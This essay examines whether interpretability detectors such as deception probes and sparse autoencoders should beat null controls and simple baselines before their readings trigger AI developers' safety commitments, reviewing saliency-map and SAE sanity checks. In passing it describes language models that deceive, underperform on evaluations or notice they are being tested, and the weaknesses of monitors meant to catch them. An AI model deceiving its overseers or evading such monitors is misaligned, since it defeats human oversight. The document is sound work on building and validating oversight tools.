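# Beating simple baselines as a condition for letting interpretability detectors trigger safety commitments

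## What is an interpretability detector, and how could one trigger a safety commitment?

An interpretability detector is a method that reads the internal activity of an AI model and outputs a score for whether some property, such as deception, is present. Most detectors now under study work on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. Researchers build them because a model's text can mislead. A model that lies well may write exactly what an honest one would, even though its internal computation differs. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by 29 researchers, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) argue that testing only inputs and outputs may miss deception, deliberate underperformance on evaluations, and answers tailored to please the user.

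Several AI developers have promised to add safeguards, or to stop, if tests show that a model has become dangerous in some stated way. Those promises have mostly concerned what a model can do, but a developer could also commit to act if an interpretability detector, which reads the model's internals, finds deception. Holding back a commercial model is expensive, so a detector that can trigger such a commitment should first be shown to work. In tests since 2018, elaborate methods for reading neural networks often did no better than a simple alternative or a scrambled copy of themselves. One possible remedy is to require a detector to beat simple baselines before its findings oblige anyone to act.

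### How the detectors work

A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The last list determines the output, and the numbers computed along the way are the network's activations. A language model computes one list, or vector, of activations at every layer for every token (a word or a piece of one). In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google with 26 layers, each vector holds 2,304 numbers. A single number rarely means much because it tends to respond to several unrelated things, so detectors look for patterns across the whole vector.

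The simplest detector is the linear probe. Write h for the activation vector. The probe multiplies each number in h by a weight and adds up the products, a sum written w·h. It then adds a constant b and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function σ:

score = σ(w·h + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Suppose a toy model has three activations, h = (2, −1, 0.5), and a probe has weights w = (1, 0.5, −2) and bias b = 0.3. The total is 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.3 = 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69. For a deception probe, this is an estimated 69% probability that the reply is deceptive, but the estimate is only as good as the examples used to train the weights.

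Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) describe a typical way of getting those weights in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. They collect truthful and deceptive replies, record the activations at one layer for each token, and fit w and b so that the scores match the labels as closely as possible. To judge a new reply, they average its activations over all the tokens and score the average. They also use a cruder method without fitting, which sets w to the average activation over the deceptive replies minus the average over the truthful ones. Either method gives a probe of about 2,300 numbers for Gemma-2-2B, and using it adds almost no computation to running the model.

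A probe can only detect concepts that someone has labeled. It also learns whatever separates the two sets of examples, which may not be the intended concept. If all the lies in the training set occur in role-play and none of the honest examples do, a probe for role-play will look like a probe for lying. Sharkey and colleagues stress that a successful probe shows that the activations correlate with a concept, not that the model uses it.

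Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels, and that is much of their appeal. An SAE is a network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few active units out of many thousands. The idea behind it, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model represents far more concepts than its vectors have entries. It does so by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations and using only a few at a time. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the standard design. An encoder turns the activation vector h into a much longer vector z:

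z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

The function f leaves most entries of z at zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations from z:

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder to make this loss small, averaged over a large body of text:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The term ‖h − ĥ‖² is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The term ‖z‖₁ adds up the sizes of the entries in z, which are called latents. This penalizes active latents, and λ sets how strongly. Some designs instead cap the number of active latents directly. For Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents and aimed for 80 to 320 to be active at a time.

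Training doesn't name the latents, so researchers do this afterwards. They gather the passages on which a latent is most active, and a person or a language model writes a short label for what the passages seem to share, such as "legal terminology" or "deceit". Sharkey and colleagues rightly treat such labels as hypotheses, since people tend to see familiar human concepts in the passages, and the same procedure yields plausible stories even for directions picked arbitrarily. For safety work, a further problem is that a latent may be active when the model recognises deception in a text but play no part in causing the model to deceive. Sharkey and colleagues think a detector that flags both recognising deception and deceiving could still help to catch the dangerous case. That seems right if the detector prompts an investigation, but less so if it halts a product, because it might do so when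 the model is only summarising a novel about a con artist.

A safety team can monitor a single latent whose label looks worrying, or it can train an SAE probe. An SAE probe is a classifier that works like a linear probe but takes one or a few latents as input instead of the raw activations.

All these methods compete with the prompted classifier, a language model that receives a transcript and a plain-language question, such as whether the assistant deceived the user, and answers with a verdict or a number. The essay *Misalignment classifiers* recommends deploying such classifiers inside AI companies to find transcripts in which an agent intentionally misbehaved. A prompted classifier needs no training examples or access to activations. But it can judge only what the transcript reveals, which is the limitation that motivated interpretability detectors.

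### How researchers score a detector

The most common measure of a detector's performance is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, often just AUC). It is the probability that the detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose three deceptive replies score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three honest ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The deceptive reply scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

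AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a developer who wants to use a detector as an alarm must still choose the score above which the alarm sounds. The false-positive rate is then the share of honest replies that set it off. Even a rate of 1% produces 10,000 false alarms in a million honest replies. If there are also 100 deceptive replies and the detector catches 60 of them, fewer than one alarm in 150 is genuine.

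A high AUROC can hide poor performance at a strict threshold. If five of 100 honest replies score above all 100 deceptive ones, and the other 95 score below them all, the AUROC is 0.95. But a developer who tolerates a false-positive rate of only 1% will catch no deceptive replies, because the five highest-scoring replies are all honest. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents that use software tools, therefore reports both the AUROC of its probes and the share of deceptive cases they catch at a fixed false-positive rate. For a detector meant to trigger a burdensome action, the share caught at a low false-positive rate is more informative.

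Both measures depend on the test examples. An out-of-distribution test uses examples that differ in kind from those used for training. In an invented example, a probe trained on lies about geography might reach an AUROC of 0.98 on new lies about geography but only 0.60 on a model that is keeping a secret. Only the second score helps much in predicting how the probe would do on unfamiliar kinds of lies. Moustafa and colleagues test their probes out of distribution on four kinds of lies, including a model trying to convince a user that it is human and a model denying that it knows how to carry out a hazardous task. Such tests matter more for activations than for most data because each token has thousands of activation values, and some will separate the training examples by chance.

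### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, describes an if-then commitment as a developer's promise to have safeguards Y ready for any model that turns out to have capability X, and to delay the model's release or further development if the safeguards need more time. The phrase goes back at least to 2023, when *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* called on companies to say in advance what they would do if they found specific "red-line" capabilities. If-then commitments are attractive because people who disagree about how soon danger will arrive can still agree to them. Such a commitment requires safeguards if the capability appears and little beyond testing if it doesn't.

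In an example Karnofsky works through in detail, the "tripwire" is a model's ability to advise a malicious person without deep expertise so well that they have a substantial chance (say, above 10%) of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer of a model with that ability may deploy it only if determined users would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may keep it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

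Karnofsky's ideal test of whether a model has crossed this tripwire would be to give novices the model and see whether they succeed more often than novices without it. Nobody can run that experiment safely, so evaluators instead give the model tasks that are strictly easier than the real one. If the model fails them after evaluators have made an honest effort to get its best performance, it probably lacks the dangerous ability.

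The same form can take a different "if", namely evidence that a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developer did not intend. Developers have been slow to write this version. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes if-then commitments as a key part of companies' safety frameworks and ties them to capability thresholds. Even where a company addressed misalignment, capability did the triggering. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explained in 2025 that its policy required a written case on the risks of misaligned goals once a model passed a certain capability threshold, whatever anyone had found about the model's goals. (In 2026 the company moved from hard commitments towards public goals, partly because, as Anthropic (2026) put it, capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated".)

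Misalignment also lacks Karnofsky's progression of easier tests. A model that cannot answer basic biology questions cannot guide a weapons project, but a model that behaves well in a simple honesty test may have noticed that it was being tested. A detector might help here. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei (2026) writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on how much people can see of its inner workings, and on whether the developer will hold the model back, by choice or under compulsion, "when something looks wrong".

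*Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, which Roger Grosse published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog in 2024, comes closest to a worked-out trigger of this kind. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy. One of Grosse's sketches relies on "features of high concern", which are internal signals of, for example, an intent to carry out a harmful plan. If these features activate more than a handful of times in deployment, the developer would discontinue the model and return to a weaker one. Grosse says that the post is not an official plan and that none of its sketches fully succeeds.

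In response to this sketch, Goldowsky-Dill asked how anyone would find such features. By design, they almost never activate in ordinary use, and SAE-type methods learn only what occurs in their training data. Researchers would have to stage the misbehaviour, for instance by prompting a model to act badly or deliberately training a flawed one, and then hope that the signal carries over to real misbehaviour. A detector used as a trigger is therefore always working out of distribution. One of the people behind the sketch agreed that this was an open problem and suggested that the rule might combine signals, so that harmful intent would count only if no other feature indicated that the thoughts belonged to a fictional character.

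An invented clause shows what such a commitment would have to pin down:

> If more than 1 in 1,000 of the model's replies in any week of internal use score above the deception detector's alarm threshold, the developer will withdraw the model from all work on the developer's own security and training systems. The model will stay withdrawn until an outside reviewer accepts an explanation. The threshold is set so that 1 in 100,000 replies known to be honest score above it.

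With a million replies a week, the developer should expect about ten false alarms, and the clause takes effect only above a thousand alarms. But the estimate of ten comes from a sample of replies known to be honest. If the model's daily work contains more fiction or talk of hacking than that sample did, false alarms could rise a hundredfold without any deception. Meanwhile, a model that deceives in one reply out of 10,000 would never trigger the clause.

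### The proposed requirement

In Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt doubts that a suspicious reading from a deception probe could by itself persuade decision-makers to take strong action, even if good theory and experiments supported the probe. He makes an exception for well-enforced commitments that already exist, and imagines a legally binding contract that works as a bet between people who are more and less worried about misalignment. If he is right, a clause written in advance is one of the few ways an internal reading could force strong action. Both parties to the bet would then want to agree beforehand on what counts as a working detector. However, after a year at Anthropic, Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that binding commitments are harder to get right than he had thought, and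 can bind a company to measures that do little for safety.

The requirement that a detector "beat simple baselines" can mean two things. One is beating a null control, a deliberately broken or randomised version of the same method. For a linear probe, that could be a probe trained on shuffled labels. For an SAE, Korznikov and colleagues fix either the encoder or the decoder at random values before training and call the comparison a "null test". The best-known early tests of this type, from 2018, were of saliency maps, images that mark the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a model's output. A null control tests whether the method detects anything real. If a detector has an AUROC of 0.90 and its randomised copy has 0.89, what the detector learned adds almost nothing to its performance, even if its labels look persuasive.

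The other meaning is beating a competing baseline, a simpler method that the developer could have used for the same job. Suppose the randomised copy reaches only 0.55 while a prompted classifier reaches 0.93. The detector, at 0.90, has found something real, but the developer would have done better to use the prompted classifier. A linear probe can be the detector being tested, as when the baseline is a prompt, or the baseline, as when the detector is an SAE.

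Few people would defend a trigger that fails its null control, but they disagree more about whether a trigger must beat competing baselines. Sharkey and colleagues rank fair comparison with relevant baselines on real tasks as the highest standard for an interpretability tool. They also hold that such a tool need not always outperform the alternatives, because it may have advantages of its own and can be used alongside them. Suppose a prompted classifier catches 80 of 100 lies and a detector catches only 70, but those 70 include 15 of the 20 that the classifier missed. Together they catch 95. Choosing between them by their separate totals would discard the detector, even though it finds most of the lies that leave no trace in the transcript. The detector would be worth keeping as long as its false alarms did not outweigh the extra catches.

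## What did the sanity checks on saliency maps show?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that some popular methods for making saliency maps produced almost the same map after the researchers replaced everything the network had learned with random numbers, so those maps don't show what the network learned.

### How a saliency map is computed

An image classifier takes in a list of pixel values x and computes a score for each class it knows, such as "junco" (a small bird) or "espresso". Write S_c(x) for the score of class c. The basic method, the gradient map, gives pixel i the value

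M_i(x) = |∂S_c(x) / ∂x_i|

The derivative measures how fast the score changes when the pixel's value changes slightly, and pixels with a large M_i appear bright on the map. For a toy classifier with two pixels and the score S = 3x₁ − 0.5x₂, the map is (3, 0.5). These are the absolute values of the classifier's weights, so changing the size of either weight changes the map.

Gradient maps of real networks look grainy, and researchers have devised many variants:

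- Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value. Integrated gradients averages the derivatives over a series of images that runs from a blank one to the real one, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two.
- SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image.
- Guided backpropagation computes the gradient backward through the layers as usual, but sets negative values to zero along the way.
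- Grad-CAM uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer and gives a coarse heat map. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that heat map by the guided-backpropagation map.

Nobody knows for certain which pixels a large network used, so researchers often judged saliency maps by eye. If the map of a bird photograph traced the bird, the network seemed to have recognised the bird. But a viewer who knows that the photograph shows a bird will readily mistake the bird's outline for an explanation of the network's output. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, note that guided backpropagation produces more appealing maps than the plain gradient, but not ones that are better in any clear sense.

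### Random weights, shuffled labels and an edge detector

In the parameter randomisation test, Adebayo and colleagues computed a saliency map for a trained network, replaced learned weights with random ones, and computed the map again. In one version they randomised the network block by block, starting at the output layer, until no learned weights remained. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. In another version they randomised a single layer at a time and left the rest intact, to see which layers each method depended on.

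They used four measures to compare the maps. Two are versions of Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. One version uses the maps' signed values and the other uses their absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch, and the fourth compares the directions of edges. When they compared gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise, all four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero, so a clearly positive score means that two maps really are similar.

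The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed however much of the network was random. For a network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays, the guided-backpropagation map for one X-ray was virtually indistinguishable from the map for the same network with completely random weights. Deciding which methods passed was partly a matter of judgement. By SSIM, Grad-CAM's maps on Inception v3 clustered with those of guided backpropagation at the high end, but the authors still counted Grad-CAM as a pass.

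Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. In the map of a junco, the bird's outline was still visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of the network, but the signed rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The outline remains because both methods multiply gradients by the input image. If four pixels of a handwritten digit have the values 0, 0, 0.9 and 0.8, multiplying them by random nonzero gradients leaves the two background pixels at zero and the other two nonzero, so the digit stays visible.

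The data randomisation test shuffles the labels of the training data, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and keeps the method and the network's design the same. The team trained a network on the shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images. If a method explains how a network connects pictures to their correct labels, its maps for this network should look very different from its maps for a normally trained one. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. The guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat, but they still marked most of a handwritten zero as evidence for the prediction, and an analyst could easily have accepted that explanation.

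*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* also compares saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that highlights sharp transitions in an image. The edge detector uses no network or training data, yet its output closely resembles some saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants. The paper explains the resemblance using a network with a single convolutional layer, which slides one small filter across the image. In this network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which neighbouring units are active. The pattern of active units is the same throughout a uniform region, so the gradient changes only where the image does, and even a random filter will trace edges.

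### Deleting the pixels that a map ranks highest

A map can depend on the network's weights and still mark the wrong pixels. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* with a procedure called remove and retrain (ROAR). They applied each saliency method to a trained ResNet-50, a common image classifier, to rank the pixels of every training and test image. They then replaced the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels with the average colour, trained five networks from scratch on the altered images, and measured their accuracy on altered test images. If a method finds the informative pixels, accuracy should drop steeply. For comparison, they also ranked pixels at random and with a Sobel filter, an edge detector.

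Retraining takes a lot of computation, since the study needed 540 altered datasets, but skipping it would have given misleading results. The original network classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet images correctly. When a random 90% of pixels were removed, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, while networks retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the altered images looking unfamiliar to the original network rather than from the lost information.

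The ImageNet results below are test accuracies in percent, and lower means a better ranking.

| Ranking method | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.65 | 69.13 | 63.53 |
| Sobel edge filter | 72.89 | 71.61 | 65.94 |
| Gradient | 72.94 | 70.97 | 66.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.17 | 72.03 | 68.20 |
| Guided backpropagation | 72.29 | 71.18 | 70.38 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (gradient) | 69.35 | 41.55 | 11.09 |
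| VarGrad (gradient) | 69.24 | 39.23 | 10.41 |

The three basic methods did worse than random deletion when half or more of the pixels were removed. (According to the paper's text, they did worse at every level, but its figures show guided backpropagation slightly ahead at 10% on all three datasets.) Ordinary SmoothGrad did no better than a single gradient map. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. Both compute 15 maps from noisy copies of the image; SmoothGrad-Squared squares them before averaging, and VarGrad takes their variance.

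A detail in this study's supplement weakens the common reading that gradient maps are no better than chance. Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by signed values, so pixels with strongly negative gradients came last. Squaring the values first made all three basic methods slightly better than random. This gives the same ranking as taking the absolute value, as the usual formula for a gradient map does. Slightly better than random is still a poor result for a tool meant to reveal what a network relies on.

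ROAR has a flaw that could also make a good map look bad. If a method finds every pixel of a heron and the researchers paint them grey, a new network can learn to recognise herons by their grey silhouettes. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that the shape of the deleted area can leak the class in this way, and that the leak is significant for popular methods on real data. Random deletion leaves no silhouette, so comparing a method with it isn't entirely fair.

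### Looking for a flaw that nobody suspects

Researchers have used explanations to catch real mistakes. In a well-known demonstration, an explanation revealed that a classifier identified wolves by the snow behind them. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studied whether this works when the user doesn't know what to look for. The researchers trained networks on images with planted cues. In one case, they added a hospital's tag to the training X-rays of all the pre-puberty children, so that a network could rely on the tag instead of the bones. Other networks learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background. The researchers counted a network as flawed if adding the cue to a new image produced the associated prediction more than 85% of the time, and as clean if every cue did so less than 10%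 of the time.

When the researchers looked at tagged X-rays, the maps of the flawed networks did mark the tag. Their SSIM with an ideal map, which marks only the tag, ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 across four methods. But the maps of clean networks, which ignored the tag, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61. On a dog-breed task, the plain gradient scored higher for the clean networks (0.76) than for the flawed ones (0.71), so an auditor who used that map as an alarm would have suspected the wrong network. The methods failed on the blurred background even when the researchers knew about it.

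The team compared flawed and clean networks on X-rays without the tag, to simulate an auditor who doesn't suspect it. Guided backpropagation gave similar maps for both (an SSIM of 0.75), so the maps would not have alerted the auditor. The other three methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39. The team counts this as a failure too, but the case is less clear because such scores mean only weak similarity by its own rule of thumb. The maps did differ, but an auditor usually has no clean network for comparison.

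In a user study that gives more direct evidence, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. People who saw only a flawed model's predictions gave it a median of 4. People who also saw SmoothGrad maps gave it a median of 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible spurious cues. The only group that clearly rejected the flawed model, with a median of 2, had received the warning and used TCAV, a method that measures how much a user-named concept affects a prediction. So the maps made people a little more doubtful but did not lead them to the flaw.

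*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a different measure of how well explanations separate flawed from clean models, and argues that some explanations may reveal cues the user doesn't know about. Even if that is right, a measure computed from both flawed and clean models doesn't show that a person with only one model would notice anything. Someone searching a language model for a hidden goal is in much the same position as the participants who received no warning.

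### Objections to the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld agree that an explanation must depend on the model, but argue that the results of the 2018 tests reflected the task as well as the method. A typical MNIST image is a single digit on a black background. The correct map for a trained network marks the digit, and a random network may well respond to the digit too, because there is nothing else in the image. The two maps can then look alike even if the method is sensitive to the model.

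Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should attend to something different from a random one. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell which digits were incomplete. In another, they paired two ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the picture from a chosen group of classes determined the correct label. Guided backpropagation passed on these tasks. For the trained network it marked only the espresso, while for a random network it marked both pictures. Yona and Greenfeld mostly show example maps instead of similarity scores, so they too rely on visual judgment, though on tasks where the right answer is known. Their results rebut the general claim that guided backpropagation is insensitive to the model, but the X-ray map would still have misled its user, whatever the method can do on other tasks.

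Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the similarity scores to rank methods. They show that a map of pure noise would come out on top. For two maps A and B, SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Two unrelated noise maps have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is close to zero and the method seems maximally sensitive to the model. Gradients in deep networks behave much like noise, which may be part of the reason why they did so well.

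They also object that randomising from the top down leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. The lower layers still respond to the fish and not to the water, and the layers above inherit that difference. Binder and colleagues prove a version of this for a single unit with random weights. If one group of its inputs is at least ten times as active as another group of equal size, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of making the larger positive contribution. Many modern networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. When the team randomised one late layer of such a network, its outputs stayed strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too.

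This explains why a good method's map might change only a little when part of a network is random. It can't explain an unchanged map when every layer is random, as in the X-ray example, because no trained lower layers remain. Binder and colleagues also point out that guided backpropagation beats several gradient methods when researchers blur the highest-ranked regions and measure how far the network's output falls. But they didn't retrain the network, and Hooker and colleagues had found that the output can fall because the altered images are unlike the training images. Blurring disturbs a picture less than blanking out pixels, so the result is still some evidence for the method. Binder and colleagues conclude that the randomisation test should only be used to check whether a map responds to randomisation at all.

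Keeping or discarding the signs in a saliency map can change the result of both kinds of test. According to Binder and colleagues, earlier work by Sundararajan and Taly showed that integrated gradients passes the cascading test if the comparison keeps the signs. In ROAR, keeping the signs makes the same method do worse than random deletion. A developer could therefore get a favourable verdict by choosing how to process the maps, unless that choice was fixed in advance.

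### What a pass proves

Researchers still use the randomisation tests, but with more caution. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, lists parameter randomisation among established ways to evaluate explanations. *Playing the network backward* (2026) applies the cascading test but leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test only to supplement others, and reports that one method's maps kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 after the last three layers were randomised.

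The tests can still change how people interpret a result. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of a classifier for crop diseases, found that SmoothGrad's maps pointed to diseased spots on leaves more often than Grad-CAM's did. When the researchers randomised the classifier's final layer, the rank correlation with the original maps fell to 0.39 for Grad-CAM but only to 0.75 for SmoothGrad. Randomising the next block as well left SmoothGrad at 0.81. Much of what SmoothGrad marked came from the image regardless of what the classifier had learned, so its greater success at locating diseased spots was weak evidence about how the classifier worked.

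Passing the parameter test proves that a method's output depends on the network's weights, and passing the data test proves that it depends on the labels the network learned from. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) rightly calls both conditions necessary but not sufficient, since a method can meet them and still be useless for the task at hand. Neither test establishes that the marked pixels caused the decision, or that a person could use the map to find a flaw.

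Comparing a map with random deletion comes closer to testing causes, but the result holds only for the model and procedure tested. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that flag AI-generated photographs in online reviews. They blurred the regions that each of 17 maps ranked highest, and checked whether the classifier's score fell further than with a random map. For their final classifier, 12 maps beat random on locally edited photographs and 8 did on fully generated ones. For an earlier classifier, which called 96 of 100 edited photographs real, no map beat random on edited photographs. The methods were the same, but there was little to explain because that classifier's output hardly varied. On the earlier classifier, filling the deleted regions with an average colour instead of a blur also turned one family of maps' advantage into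 a disadvantage. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that rankings from deletion tests generally depend on the filling chosen.

Kuturin and colleagues also show that random noise can be too weak a control, because a map can easily beat it while barely beating a simple baseline that ignores the classifier. They measured how well each map located the edited part of a photograph. A random map scored 0.170 and their best map scored 0.466, but the simple baseline, a blob in the middle of the frame, scored 0.462 because people tend to edit things near the centre.

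Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared 13 methods on eight image networks and found that rankings established on convolutional networks do not reliably hold for transformers, the family that includes today's language models. A detector that passed its null control on one model would therefore need to pass again on the next model before a commitment relied on it.

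Nobody knew what the correct saliency map was, so the early tests measured whether a map changed, and noise could pass them. Deception detectors have an advantage here because researchers can collect replies they know to be honest or deceptive. They can then compare the real detector's AUROC with that of a randomised copy. Noise scores about 0.5 on this test and fails. Korznikov and colleagues' null tests of SAEs also compare a trained method with a partly random one.

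## Do sparse autoencoders beat randomised versions of themselves?

Trained SAEs reconstruct a model's activations much better than partly randomised copies do. But the copies do nearly as well on several of the metrics researchers use to argue that latents are meaningful, so those metrics are weak evidence that an SAE has learned anything. Researchers had already found a similar problem with ordinary probes.

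### Probes that can learn random labels

In the late 2010s, researchers trained probes on language models to find out whether the models represented grammar. If a probe could distinguish nouns from verbs with 97% accuracy, the activations seemed to encode parts of speech. But because the probe is itself a trained classifier, it can memorise that "table" is a noun even if the activations merely identify each word.

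Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a null control for this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, the same one wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A language model cannot have learned arbitrary labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. They defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

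Suppose the real task is to label "dog" and "tree" as nouns and "run" and "sing" as verbs. A control task might put "dog" and "sing" in class A and "tree" and "run" in class B. A probe with 95% accuracy on the real task and 90% on the control has a selectivity of 5 points, and memorisation could explain most of its success. If it reached only 60% on the control, its selectivity would be 35 points, and its accuracy on the real task would be better evidence about the model.

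Hewitt and Liang's main test used ELMo, a language model from 2018, and 45 parts of speech. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes look equally good if judged only by accuracy on the real task. Cutting the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely lowered its accuracy on the real task.

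*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to this one. The control task gives each word a single fixed label, unlike part-of-speech tagging, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best possible solver therefore only memorises each word's label, so the control detects just that shortcut, and a probe may use others.

Researchers now design the control around the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help the model when copied into a run where it answers directly. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels only among activations at the same position. The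 real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC on one model and 0.263 on another. Shuffling labels separately within role-play and within ordinary conversation would similarly expose a deception probe that only detects role-play, because the probe would do about as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

### SAEs trained on random networks

An SAE has no labels to memorise, so it needs a different null control. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model and then trained a new SAE on its activations. The 2018 tests of saliency maps had randomised image classifiers in a similar way. Heap, Lawson and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some random models had weights drawn to match the mean and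 variance of the trained weights, and others were Pythia models before any training. As a further control, they fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each token, so its activations had no consistent relation to the text.

To score each SAE, a language model labelled 100 of its latents. It then read passages with certain tokens marked and judged from each label whether the marks showed where that latent was active. For the largest Pythia model, the AUROC of these judgments was about the same whether the SAE came from the trained model or a randomised one, while the noise control scored near chance. For the smallest models, SAEs from the trained model scored more clearly above those from the randomised one.

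A random network can yield latents with accurate labels because text has structure before any network processes it. Suppose each input vector x is a sum of a few of many concept directions, written x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying x by a random weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not z, so an SAE can still find the few active entries. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy networks that random layers can make data sparser, and they leave open whether this effect or the structure already in the text matters more.

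The latents in the trained and random models did differ in a way the label scores didn't capture. Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of each latent's activity over tokens, which is zero if the latent is active on a single token and rises as its activity spreads over more. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, where latents are more likely to represent something abstract. In the random models, it was mostly lower and did not rise in this way. But entropy can't replace the label score, because it was also high for the noise control.

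Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average label score doesn't prove that an SAE has found anything the model learned. A latent labelled "deceit" could earn an excellent score by being active on the word "lie". Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim that SAEs capture nothing more from a trained model than from a random one.

### Recovering planted features

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues first tested SAEs on synthetic data. They chose 3,200 feature directions, built each data point from a few of them, and trained four types of SAE on the results. An SAE recovers a feature if one of its decoder vectors points in nearly the same direction. To measure how well it rebuilds the data, they used the explained variance:

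EV = 1 − Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is a data point, ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction and h̄ is the average data point. Perfect reconstruction gives 1, and always outputting the average gives 0.

Three of the four types (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the 3,200 features. This can happen because an SAE can rebuild a feature by combining decoder vectors that point in other directions. Suppose the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the SAE's decoder vectors are (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Half of the first vector plus half of the second gives exactly (1, 0), and half of the first plus half of the third gives exactly (0, 1), although none of the three points along either feature. The sparsity penalty discourages using two active latents where one would be enough, but it doesn't guarantee that the SAE will learn the true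 features. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the true sparse code generally can't be uniquely recovered unless the feature directions meet certain conditions, such as not being too similar to one another.

The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features in one setting and 43% in another. TopK keeps a fixed number of latents active for every input, whereas BatchTopK fixes only the average number over a batch. If such a small design difference matters this much, the failure is not inherent to SAEs. On real activations, however, TopK had no such advantage over its randomised copies. Korznikov and colleagues infer that its success was an artefact of the synthetic data. But TopK may recover more features in real models too, and the scores available there may be unable to detect it.

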